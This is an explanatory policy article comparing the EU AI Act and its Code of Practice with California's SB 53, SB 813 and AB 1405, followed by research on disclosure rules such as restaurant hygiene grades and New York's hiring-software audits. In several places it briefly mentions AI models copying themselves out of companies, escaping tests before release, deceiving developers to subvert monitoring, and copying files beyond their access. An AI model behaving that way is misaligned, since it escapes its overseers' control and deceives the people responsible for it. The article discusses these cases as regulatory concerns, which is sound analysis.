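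The required protection against model theft also depends partly on the developer's judgement, because each company defines the attackers it wants to keep out. These attackers must include insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company, and outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company must defend against government hackers only if it expects them to attack, though a leading developer would find it hard to claim that it doesn't. The requirement ends when a developer publishes the model's parameters, since they can no longer be stolen.

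Samwald and colleagues also ask that a board committee or similar body oversee systemic risk, and that the executive who monitors it not also run research or product development. Companies may choose other arrangements, but those that choose this one can presume that they have met the requirement. Retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities would count against a company's risk culture.

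### What the AI Office and outside evaluators see

The developer then gives the AI Office a model report. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation fail. It also includes every relevant test result, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and a description of the safeguards and their limitations. The samples are useful because a summary score can hide a test that went badly wrong. Officials can ask for more samples. The developer normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

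The deadline is weaker, because the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, or even finish reading it, before the model is released. The company must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full version can arrive up to 15 business days later, but in that case the company must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

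Most of the information goes to the regulator, which can require more. A signatory publishes shortened versions of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove trade secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

Outside evaluators must also test each model before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one that the developer can treat as a safe point of comparison. A model released before July 2025 can serve as this comparison without having gone through the Code's process, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception shouldn't help frontier developers much, because their new models will usually be more capable than anything from 2025. The second is for a developer that has searched early, for instance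 through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. That developer must still allow for the extra uncertainty of having no outside test.

The developer chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice. Samwald and colleagues require the evaluators to be financially independent of the company, a stricter standard than many testing contracts suggest. How strict it is in practice depends on whether a small organisation that gets much of its income from a few developers counts as dependent on any one of them.

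After release, a developer generally has to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements are probably the most useful part of the Code for researchers who don't trust the developer's own tests.

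### Incident deadlines

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues turned this into deadlines that depend on the type of harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
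| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have more time to report a death than a break-in, probably because a break-in can still be spreading while the developer writes its report, and an early warning could help other organisations protect themselves.

An indirect contribution by the model, or a reasonable suspicion that it was involved, is enough to trigger a report. The first report describes what happened, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has dealt with the incident, and a final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days after that.

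The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer with poor monitoring may not find out for weeks and would still meet the deadline if it then reported promptly, though the poor monitoring could itself break its other commitments. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives companies some leeway. A company has to decide for itself, for example, when a breach is "serious". Near misses don't trigger a report on their own, although they can force the company to reassess a model.

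### When the duties begin

The Act is least clear about models that a developer hasn't released. Two parts of it pull in different directions.

The first is an exclusion for models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A developer can therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority over a model still in training.

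However, Article 52 starts the duty to notify much earlier. A company has two weeks from the moment its model qualifies for the upper tier, or from the moment "it becomes known that it will" do so. A company that has planned a large enough training run may know this before training begins. Lawmakers would have had little reason to require such early notice if they thought that models in training were entirely outside the law.

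Internal use is an even harder case, and much of the argument is about what "placing on the market" means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets the term broadly to include providing access to a model through downloads, cloud services or other software. It also includes using a model only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

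The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Recital 97 to explain that a developer has normally placed its model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but don't create duties themselves. There is an exception for purely internal processes that affect neither customers nor anyone's rights, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. So a company that builds an unreleased frontier model into a coding tool its engineers use may already have placed the model on the market.

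A company based in California could reply that an internal tool in San Francisco isn't on the EU market. The recital doesn't settle whether that is correct. The company's position would be weaker if engineers in Paris or Dublin also used the tool, or if the tool were essential to a service it sells in Europe.

For signatories, the Code fills part of the gap. Samwald and colleagues, citing two other recitals, ask developers to assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life, including during development. "Use" in the Code includes the developer's own use, and signatories may not continue developing a model or release it if its risks are unacceptable.

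The practical effect is easiest to see with an imaginary model. A developer starts a training run in January, knowing that it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in February. Its engineers begin using the model for their own work in April, and customers get it in July. The duties would then arise roughly as follows:

- By mid-January the developer has to notify the Commission.
- By mid-February, if it has signed the Code, it must have approved its safety framework, because the limit is four weeks after notification. The framework must also be in place at least two weeks before release.
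- From January to July it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen itself, such as after a certain amount of computation or when more staff get access.
- In April, when internal use starts, it may or may not have placed the model on the market, depending on the arguments above. If it has, the full assessment and the model report are already due.
- By July they are certainly due.

In this example, the rules are least clear from April to June, when a capable model is working inside the company with real tools. The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour or outside evaluation. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the notification is its only obligation. This ambiguity became a practical problem in 2026, when models escaped from tests before their release.

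### What the Commission can order

The European Commission has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and company staff discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk. It held these before August 2026 and planned to continue them, using its formal powers only when dialogue isn't enough.

The mildest formal step is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, officials can ask for the documents that a developer has to keep and for anything else they need to check compliance. They must explain the purpose and set a deadline. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request on its behalf. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken the rules, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using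 general-purpose AI models* (2026).

The Commission can then evaluate the model and demand access to it for that purpose. This power is crucial for checking a safety report because it lets officials repeat the tests themselves.

Beyond that, the European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request where "necessary and appropriate":

1. The developer must comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the duties of all developers and the EU representatives of foreign ones.
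2. It must reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU.
3. It must restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it.

A company that refuses a request can face a fine. But the first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for frontier models. The Commission can tell a developer that has neglected its copyright policy to comply, but if the developer has neglected its risk assessment, officials have to take another route, such as evaluating the model themselves, restricting it or fining the company. They may also accept a promise from the company to reduce the risk, and make that promise legally binding.

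The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Some press reports wrongly give the maximum as 7%. That is the maximum for practices the Act bans outright, according to the list of penalties in the legal database Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

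The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company, intentionally or through negligence, broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. The Commission must first show the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, lower or raise it. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount, so signing the Code may reduce a later fine.

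These powers allow the Commission to overrule a developer that has set its acceptable level of risk too high, but not to set that level in advance for all developers. The developer also decides whether to train a more capable model, which outside evaluators to hire and when to release the model, as long as it can defend those decisions.

The Commission's powers are weakest before a model is released. Article 93 lets it restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it, but does not expressly let it stop a training run or shut down a model that exists only inside a company. The Commission might be able to do either by ordering the developer to reduce risk, if the Act applies to the model at that stage. It would first have to evaluate the model, while the developer continued to use it.

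## What California requires, and how it differs from the EU

California nearly enacted a law that dealt with unreleased models more directly than the AI Act does. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or used a great deal of computing power, according to PYMNTS's *California Governor Blocks AI Safety Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach*. The bill would also have required outside safety audits and made developers' legal liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

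SB 1047 would also have imposed a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm. Courts use the same idea in ordinary negligence cases, asking what a careful company would have done. A developer with a poor safety plan could therefore have lost in court even if it had followed the plan fully. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, call the bill's liability rule modest compared with those in other industries, because it applied only to mass casualties or to damage above $500 million.

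In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law about the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence. PYMNTS notes that more than 100 employees of AI companies had urged him to sign, but Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections.

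Newsom then set up the group that wrote the 2025 California report. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Stein and Harris complained that the report barely addressed liability, and compared the working group to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The comparison is pointed because the report itself uses both industries as warnings, but it's a little unfair, since California had a law within four months of the report.

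Newsom signed that law, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. It contains no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no new liability for harm. It also drops the duty of care, leaving only an observation in the opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and findings create no obligations. Newsom's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues.

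### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run intended to use that much computation, even if it never releases anything. SB 53 therefore avoids the European argument about when a model used only inside a company has been placed on the market, although several of the law's duties still start at release.

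SB 53 hardly applies to companies that only use another company's model. Fine points out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that a business building an application on a frontier model hasn't trained that model, and that its own fine-tuning is very unlikely to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027 would therefore not count as large until January 2028. A laboratory funded mainly by investors might not count for years, even if it spent several hundred million dollars on one training run.

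Legislators knew these thresholds might turn out to be wrong. They wrote into the findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and told California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, but changing California's takes a new law.

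### A published framework that binds its author

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. It also has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

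SB 53 requires a company only to describe its approach to each subject, and mostly lets the company decide what that approach is. A company could probably satisfy the law by stating in its framework that it uses outside evaluators whenever its safety team considers this useful. But under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer needs outside evaluators before release unless one of two exceptions applies.

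A company does, however, have to keep the promises it makes in its framework. If it promises not to release any model above a certain hacking ability until monitoring software is running, then releases one anyway because the software is late, it has broken SB 53 even if nobody is harmed. The Attorney General wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the company was careless, only that the company didn't do what it had written, which is much easier to prove than negligence.

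The company can change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It could, for example, relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 5 March and publish the change and its justification at the end of the month. It must still publish a summary of its risk assessment by the release date, and it may not make misleading statements in the meantime, so an attentive reader might notice the change earlier.

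### Reports at release and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company below the revenue line has to include only basic information, none of it about the model's dangers: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

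A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer can include this information in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. No regulator has to review or approve the report before the model is released.

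Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original text for five years, so a court could later see what they removed.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries may become a formality, with companies filing the same text every quarter, unless the office analyses them and shares something useful. That could well happen, but California still requires regular information about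 unreleased models at a stage when European developers can dispute whether their full duties have begun.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. An incorrect statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

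### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers of every size must report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature listed four kinds, and small differences in wording determine whether a developer must report an event. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Kind of incident | Key words of the definition | What would probably fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model | "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury" | Spies copy the weights, and nobody gets hurt |
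| Catastrophe | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | A criminal uses a model's advice to make a chemical weapon that injures ten people |
| Loss of control | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | An escaped agent deletes a hospital's billing records |
| Deception of the developer | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | A model does this in a test designed to provoke it |

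The second kind of reportable incident depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, so it seems to require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. A lawyer could argue that smaller harm from the same sort of event also counts, since the incident's definition just says "harm". But a company will probably choose the reading that doesn't require it to report.

Only the last kind of incident, deception by a model, can occur before anybody has been harmed. CalMatters leaves it out when it describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer is the first to judge. A model that finds an unguarded route to the internet may not have deceived anyone, which is one reason Newsom asked in September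 2026 for advice on extending the reporting duty to more loss-of-control incidents.

The part of the law that protects whistleblowers defines the same term more broadly, so that theft of a model's weights also counts if it leads to property damage. An employee can therefore be responsible for preventing a kind of incident that the company doesn't have to report.

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shortest deadline in the EU's Code is two days, but in most other situations California allows more time than the Code or requires no report. For example, if spies stole a model's weights without hurting anyone, a company that follows the Code would have to report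 the theft to the AI Office within five days, even though California would not require a report.

The office must review the developers' reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office may let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is about as strict or stricter. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could end up receiving none from developers.

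### Staff who speak up, and what a violation costs

No official routinely checks what developers claim, so SB 53 relies heavily on employees to report problems. It forbids developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who discloses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and generally share the reports with directors every quarter.

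An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. National Law Review notes that the protection against retaliation is the only part of the law that private individuals can enforce in court.

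SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees a model copying files it shouldn't touch has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects her if she reports a violation, but an alarming event at a frontier developer often isn't one. Contractors and former employees aren't covered either, and Newsom's advisers recommended in November 2026 that the state add them, according to CalMatters.

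The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, for example whether a framework that stays unpublished for a month is one violation or thirty. A company with revenue of $20 billion would have to commit 600 maximum-penalty violations in California to match the largest European fine.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't, because its penalty clause names only large developers. Fine also says the law doesn't address enforcement against these smaller companies, apart from the whistleblower rules.

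The state might instead use California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices. SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so the Attorney General could argue that a small developer's breach of SB 53 is itself an unlawful practice. The penalty would be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation under that law from each defendant in its suit against OpenAI. An order to stop the practice would probably matter more, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept the argument for SB 53.

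### Auditors that nobody has to hire

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who might check developers' claims. Neither law makes verification compulsory, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. The last section of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit or engage a verifier in order to develop or run an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

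SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The agency must write the criteria, and can suspend or remove an organisation that hides a conflict of interest or does poor work. Newsom moved the deadline for the criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027 by executive order, according to Mondaq.

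A verifier may take money from the company it assesses, as long as it charges market rates and the payment doesn't depend on the result. These conditions prevent the crudest form of corruption, payment for a favorable result, but they don't remove the verifier's wish to be hired again, which the METR staff member described to state senators.

An earlier draft was more ambitious. According to the California Assembly, it would have had a new state commission publish two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and another for developers that substantially exceed it. The final law has no commission and only asks the agency to identify standards with help from working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

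AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California unless they are listed in a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The executive order moved the register's opening forward to 2027. According to Mondaq, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. They must report whether the client followed its internal safety standards, and what the audit couldn't establish.

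An audit is covered if it examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would presumably qualify. A laboratory test of how well a model can plan a cyberattack might not qualify if the developer ordered it for its own information.

One reason a company might pay for an audit is that under SB 813 the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. But an audit could also hurt the company in court, since one that found problems the company then ignored would be strong evidence for the other side. A company that fears this may avoid audits.

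A developer could also make verification compulsory for itself by stating in its SB 53 framework that a designated verifier will examine its safeguards every year. Skipping an examination would then be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the developer had first changed the framework.

Legislators may soon require audits that are now voluntary. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws lay the groundwork for later audit requirements. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that by late November Newsom's administration had drafted legislation to require outside oversight of large developers.

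### The two systems compared

The table compares SB 53 with the AI Act's rules for frontier models, including the Code of Practice where it supplies the detail.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market; the heavier duties presumptively start above 10²⁵ FLOP, or when the Commission designates a model, whatever the company's revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; the heavier duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million |
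| Disclosure | Mostly confidential, to the AI Office; the public gets a summary of the training content and, where necessary, short versions of safety documents | Frameworks and release reports are public, with redactions; incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential |
| Duty to reduce risk | Yes, though the developer proposes what level is acceptable | No general duty; large developers must do what their frameworks promise |
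| Internal use | Unclear when the full legal duties begin; the Code covers risks throughout development | Large developers must cover it in their frameworks and send regular summaries |
| Power to stop a release | No approval needed beforehand, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None in SB 53 |
| Incident test | Serious harm to health, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights, or a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
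| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Whistleblowers | The general EU directive on whistleblowers, which expressly covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Special protection for staff who work on catastrophic risk; an anonymous channel at large developers |

California's rules are weaker than the EU's in most rows of the table. The exceptions are public disclosure, internal use and perhaps whistleblowers, which all concern how information gets out of a company. SB 53 gives officials little power to act on that information.

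### Two models from a small company

The thresholds matter a great deal for a company that is technically advanced but doesn't yet earn much, such as a start-up with annual revenue of $200 million that offers its models in both Europe and California.

The start-up's first model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, three times the European threshold, so the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. The company therefore has all the duties of the upper tier, unless it can convince the Commission that the model is an exception. It could be fined up to €15 million, because the maximum is the higher of that amount and 3% of revenue, which would be only $6 million. The same model is below California's threshold. Assuming that the company hasn't started training anything larger, it isn't a frontier developer and SB 53 requires nothing of it. Even the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic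 risk doesn't apply.

The start-up then raises more money and trains a second model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its EU duties hardly change, since it already had the full set, but it now counts as a frontier developer in California. It must publish the short transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect its safety staff's right to speak up. Because its revenue is below $500 million, it doesn't need a framework, and it doesn't have to publish a risk assessment or tell the state anything about internal use. SB 53 also provides no fine if it ignores its reporting duties.

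If a parent company with revenue of $400 million had owned the start-up throughout the previous year, their combined revenue would exceed $500 million and all the heavier duties would apply, even though the model would be no more dangerous. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company's model can do, although it is a reasonable measure of whether the company can afford compliance staff.

For now, this gap probably excludes few of the most capable models, because the best-known frontier developers have revenues far above $500 million. It would matter more if training became cheaper or if well-funded newcomers caught up. The European rules would cover such a newcomer from the start, but they also impose the same basic duties on a company whose model is well behind the leaders.

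### The case for each design

Supporters of the California law mostly defend it as a way to gather evidence before regulating further, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* and Singer and Phillips-Robins' *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) both do. Supporters might add that if nobody knows which safeguards work, a law that prescribes specific ones could force every company to make the same mistake.

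Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company would have preferred federal rules but argued that AI development wouldn't pause until Washington agreed on some. It also liked that the bill required disclosure instead of prescribing technical methods. Anthropic had an interest in the bill, since it already published the kind of document the law requires and some competitors did so less consistently. The California Legislature likewise found that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough.

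The lack of a comprehensive federal framework is another reason for SB 53's modest scope. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom's hope that the law would serve as a blueprint for other states in the absence of one from Congress. Other states can copy a short disclosure law fairly easily, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. A full system like the EU's needs a regulator with the staff to run it, which few states have.

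The argument for the European design is that outsiders can't protect themselves with information alone. A hospital that reads about a model's hacking abilities can patch its software, but it can't make the developer delay the release. The Commission has at least some power to intervene on its behalf. The AI Office can also receive details that nobody should publish, such as which prompts got past a filter on biological weapons questions or what a model did in a dangerous test. A published summary of such a test has to be vague about the details an expert would want to check. The EU also requires developers to reduce risk whether or not journalists or customers take an interest.

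Still, California's public disclosure lets people outside government scrutinize a developer's decisions, which confidential reports don't. Suppose a developer relaxes its threshold for cyberattack abilities shortly before a launch. Under the Code, the AI Office would get access to the new framework within five business days and could object, but the public may never find out, and if the officials are busy or reluctant to confront the company, nothing more will happen. In California no official could stop the launch, but within 30 days anyone could read the new threshold, compare it with the old one and judge the company's reasons.

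Far more people can check a published framework than work at the AI Office. A watchdog group can accuse a company of breaking its framework, as one did in 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Employees who have never seen their company's confidential filings can notice when its practice doesn't match its published framework. Researchers can compare developers and identify which has the weakest rules. Governments elsewhere can read the frameworks, although they have no right to see the AI Office's files.

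Public documents also keep some pressure on the regulator. If an agency does nothing about a violation that everyone can see, legislators and reporters can ask why, which is much harder when only the agency has read the report.

The leading developers operate in both places, so the two systems can support each other. A company that publishes a reassuring summary in California while giving the AI Office alarming test results takes a legal risk, because misleading the public about catastrophic risk violates SB 53. But California would have to learn of the contradiction, and European confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can pass on. A whistleblower who had seen both documents might be most likely to reveal it.

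California keeps incident reports and summaries on internal use confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and combined form. Because there are so few frontier developers and the bar for reporting is so high, the office may struggle to write anything informative without revealing which company was involved.

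## What disclosure rules have achieved in other fields

Restaurants, hospitals, schools and employers have had to publish information about themselves, some for long enough that researchers could measure the effects. The findings are mixed, and the most famous success is now in doubt.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county had ordered restaurants to display a card in the window with the grade from their latest health inspection, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring these restaurants for years, but now customers could see the result. Because nothing else had changed, economists had a rare chance to study the effect of disclosure on its own.

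*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used data on 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and found that hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. The paper also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions by 20%.

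The hospital result was the most important of the three, because a fall in illness suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner. Scores might have risen just because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost an owner money. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

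Ho and his co-authors had wanted to build on that finding in a trial of their own in Seattle. They collected hospital data going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964, and discovered that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. The original hospital data started in 1995, too late to show the whole outbreak. As it subsided, cases fell across the region, including in Orange County, which has no restaurant grades:

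| Year | Los Angeles County, salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, salmonella cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its rules, but the method found about the same benefit there as in Los Angeles.

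Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They confirmed that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was statistically insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is hard to believe, because the rule would have had to affect those counties as much as Los Angeles itself. The outbreak is a better explanation, because cases were already falling in both places before any restaurant put up a card.

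Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reason to think diners paid attention to the cards. But without the hospital result, nobody can say how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. This doubt is greater for frontier AI, where developers design and mark many of their own tests.

### Other report cards

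Studies of other published ratings give little reason for optimism. In the research that Ho and colleagues summarise, report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was minimal. Grades given to schools affected local house prices only until people noticed how much the grades varied by chance. Report cards on heart surgery apparently did harm, because hospitals could improve their results by choosing which patients to treat. An AI developer could similarly choose tests on which its model looks safe.

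How officials present information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get a second one. These customers saw the information while choosing where to eat, and they had plenty of alternatives.

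Those who disclose information can also exploit loopholes. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 transparency policies by Fung and co-authors, which found that disclosure was often ineffective or even counterproductive, partly because of such loopholes and partly because the information was poor.

### How incident reports helped to stop an outbreak

The salmonella outbreak is also evidence about a different kind of disclosure, in which professionals report harm to an authority. California requires doctors, laboratories and schools to report cases of salmonella and certain other diseases to local health departments. These reports include many more cases than hospital records do. Between 1995 and 1999, Los Angeles had an average of 1,701 laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases a year, but only 213 hospital admissions.

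According to Ho and colleagues, the reports showed a steep rise in the strain associated with eggs. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to a single large egg ranch, and five counties jointly warned the public about raw eggs. Egg producers, who stood to lose a lot of business, introduced testing, vaccination and stricter hygiene. These measures probably account for much of the later fall in cases. If so, incident reporting did more for public health in this case than restaurant grades, even though the grades were credited with the fall.

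This is an encouraging precedent for the incident reports that the AI Act and SB 53 require. But the health departments had several advantages that an AI regulator lacks. They knew the disease, a laboratory could confirm each case, and the reports came mostly from doctors and laboratories with no stake in egg sales, whereas an AI developer reports on its own product. The departments also had thousands of cases and a lot of time. Egg-related cases had been increasing for about six years when the five counties issued their warning in 1995.

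### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer in subject to AI regulation. Since July 2023, employers who use certain kinds of automated hiring software have had to commission a yearly audit of how it treats applicants of different sexes and races, publish the results and disclose its use to applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). In a longer search for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 116 audits published by early November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, but an industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often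 includes some automated screening.

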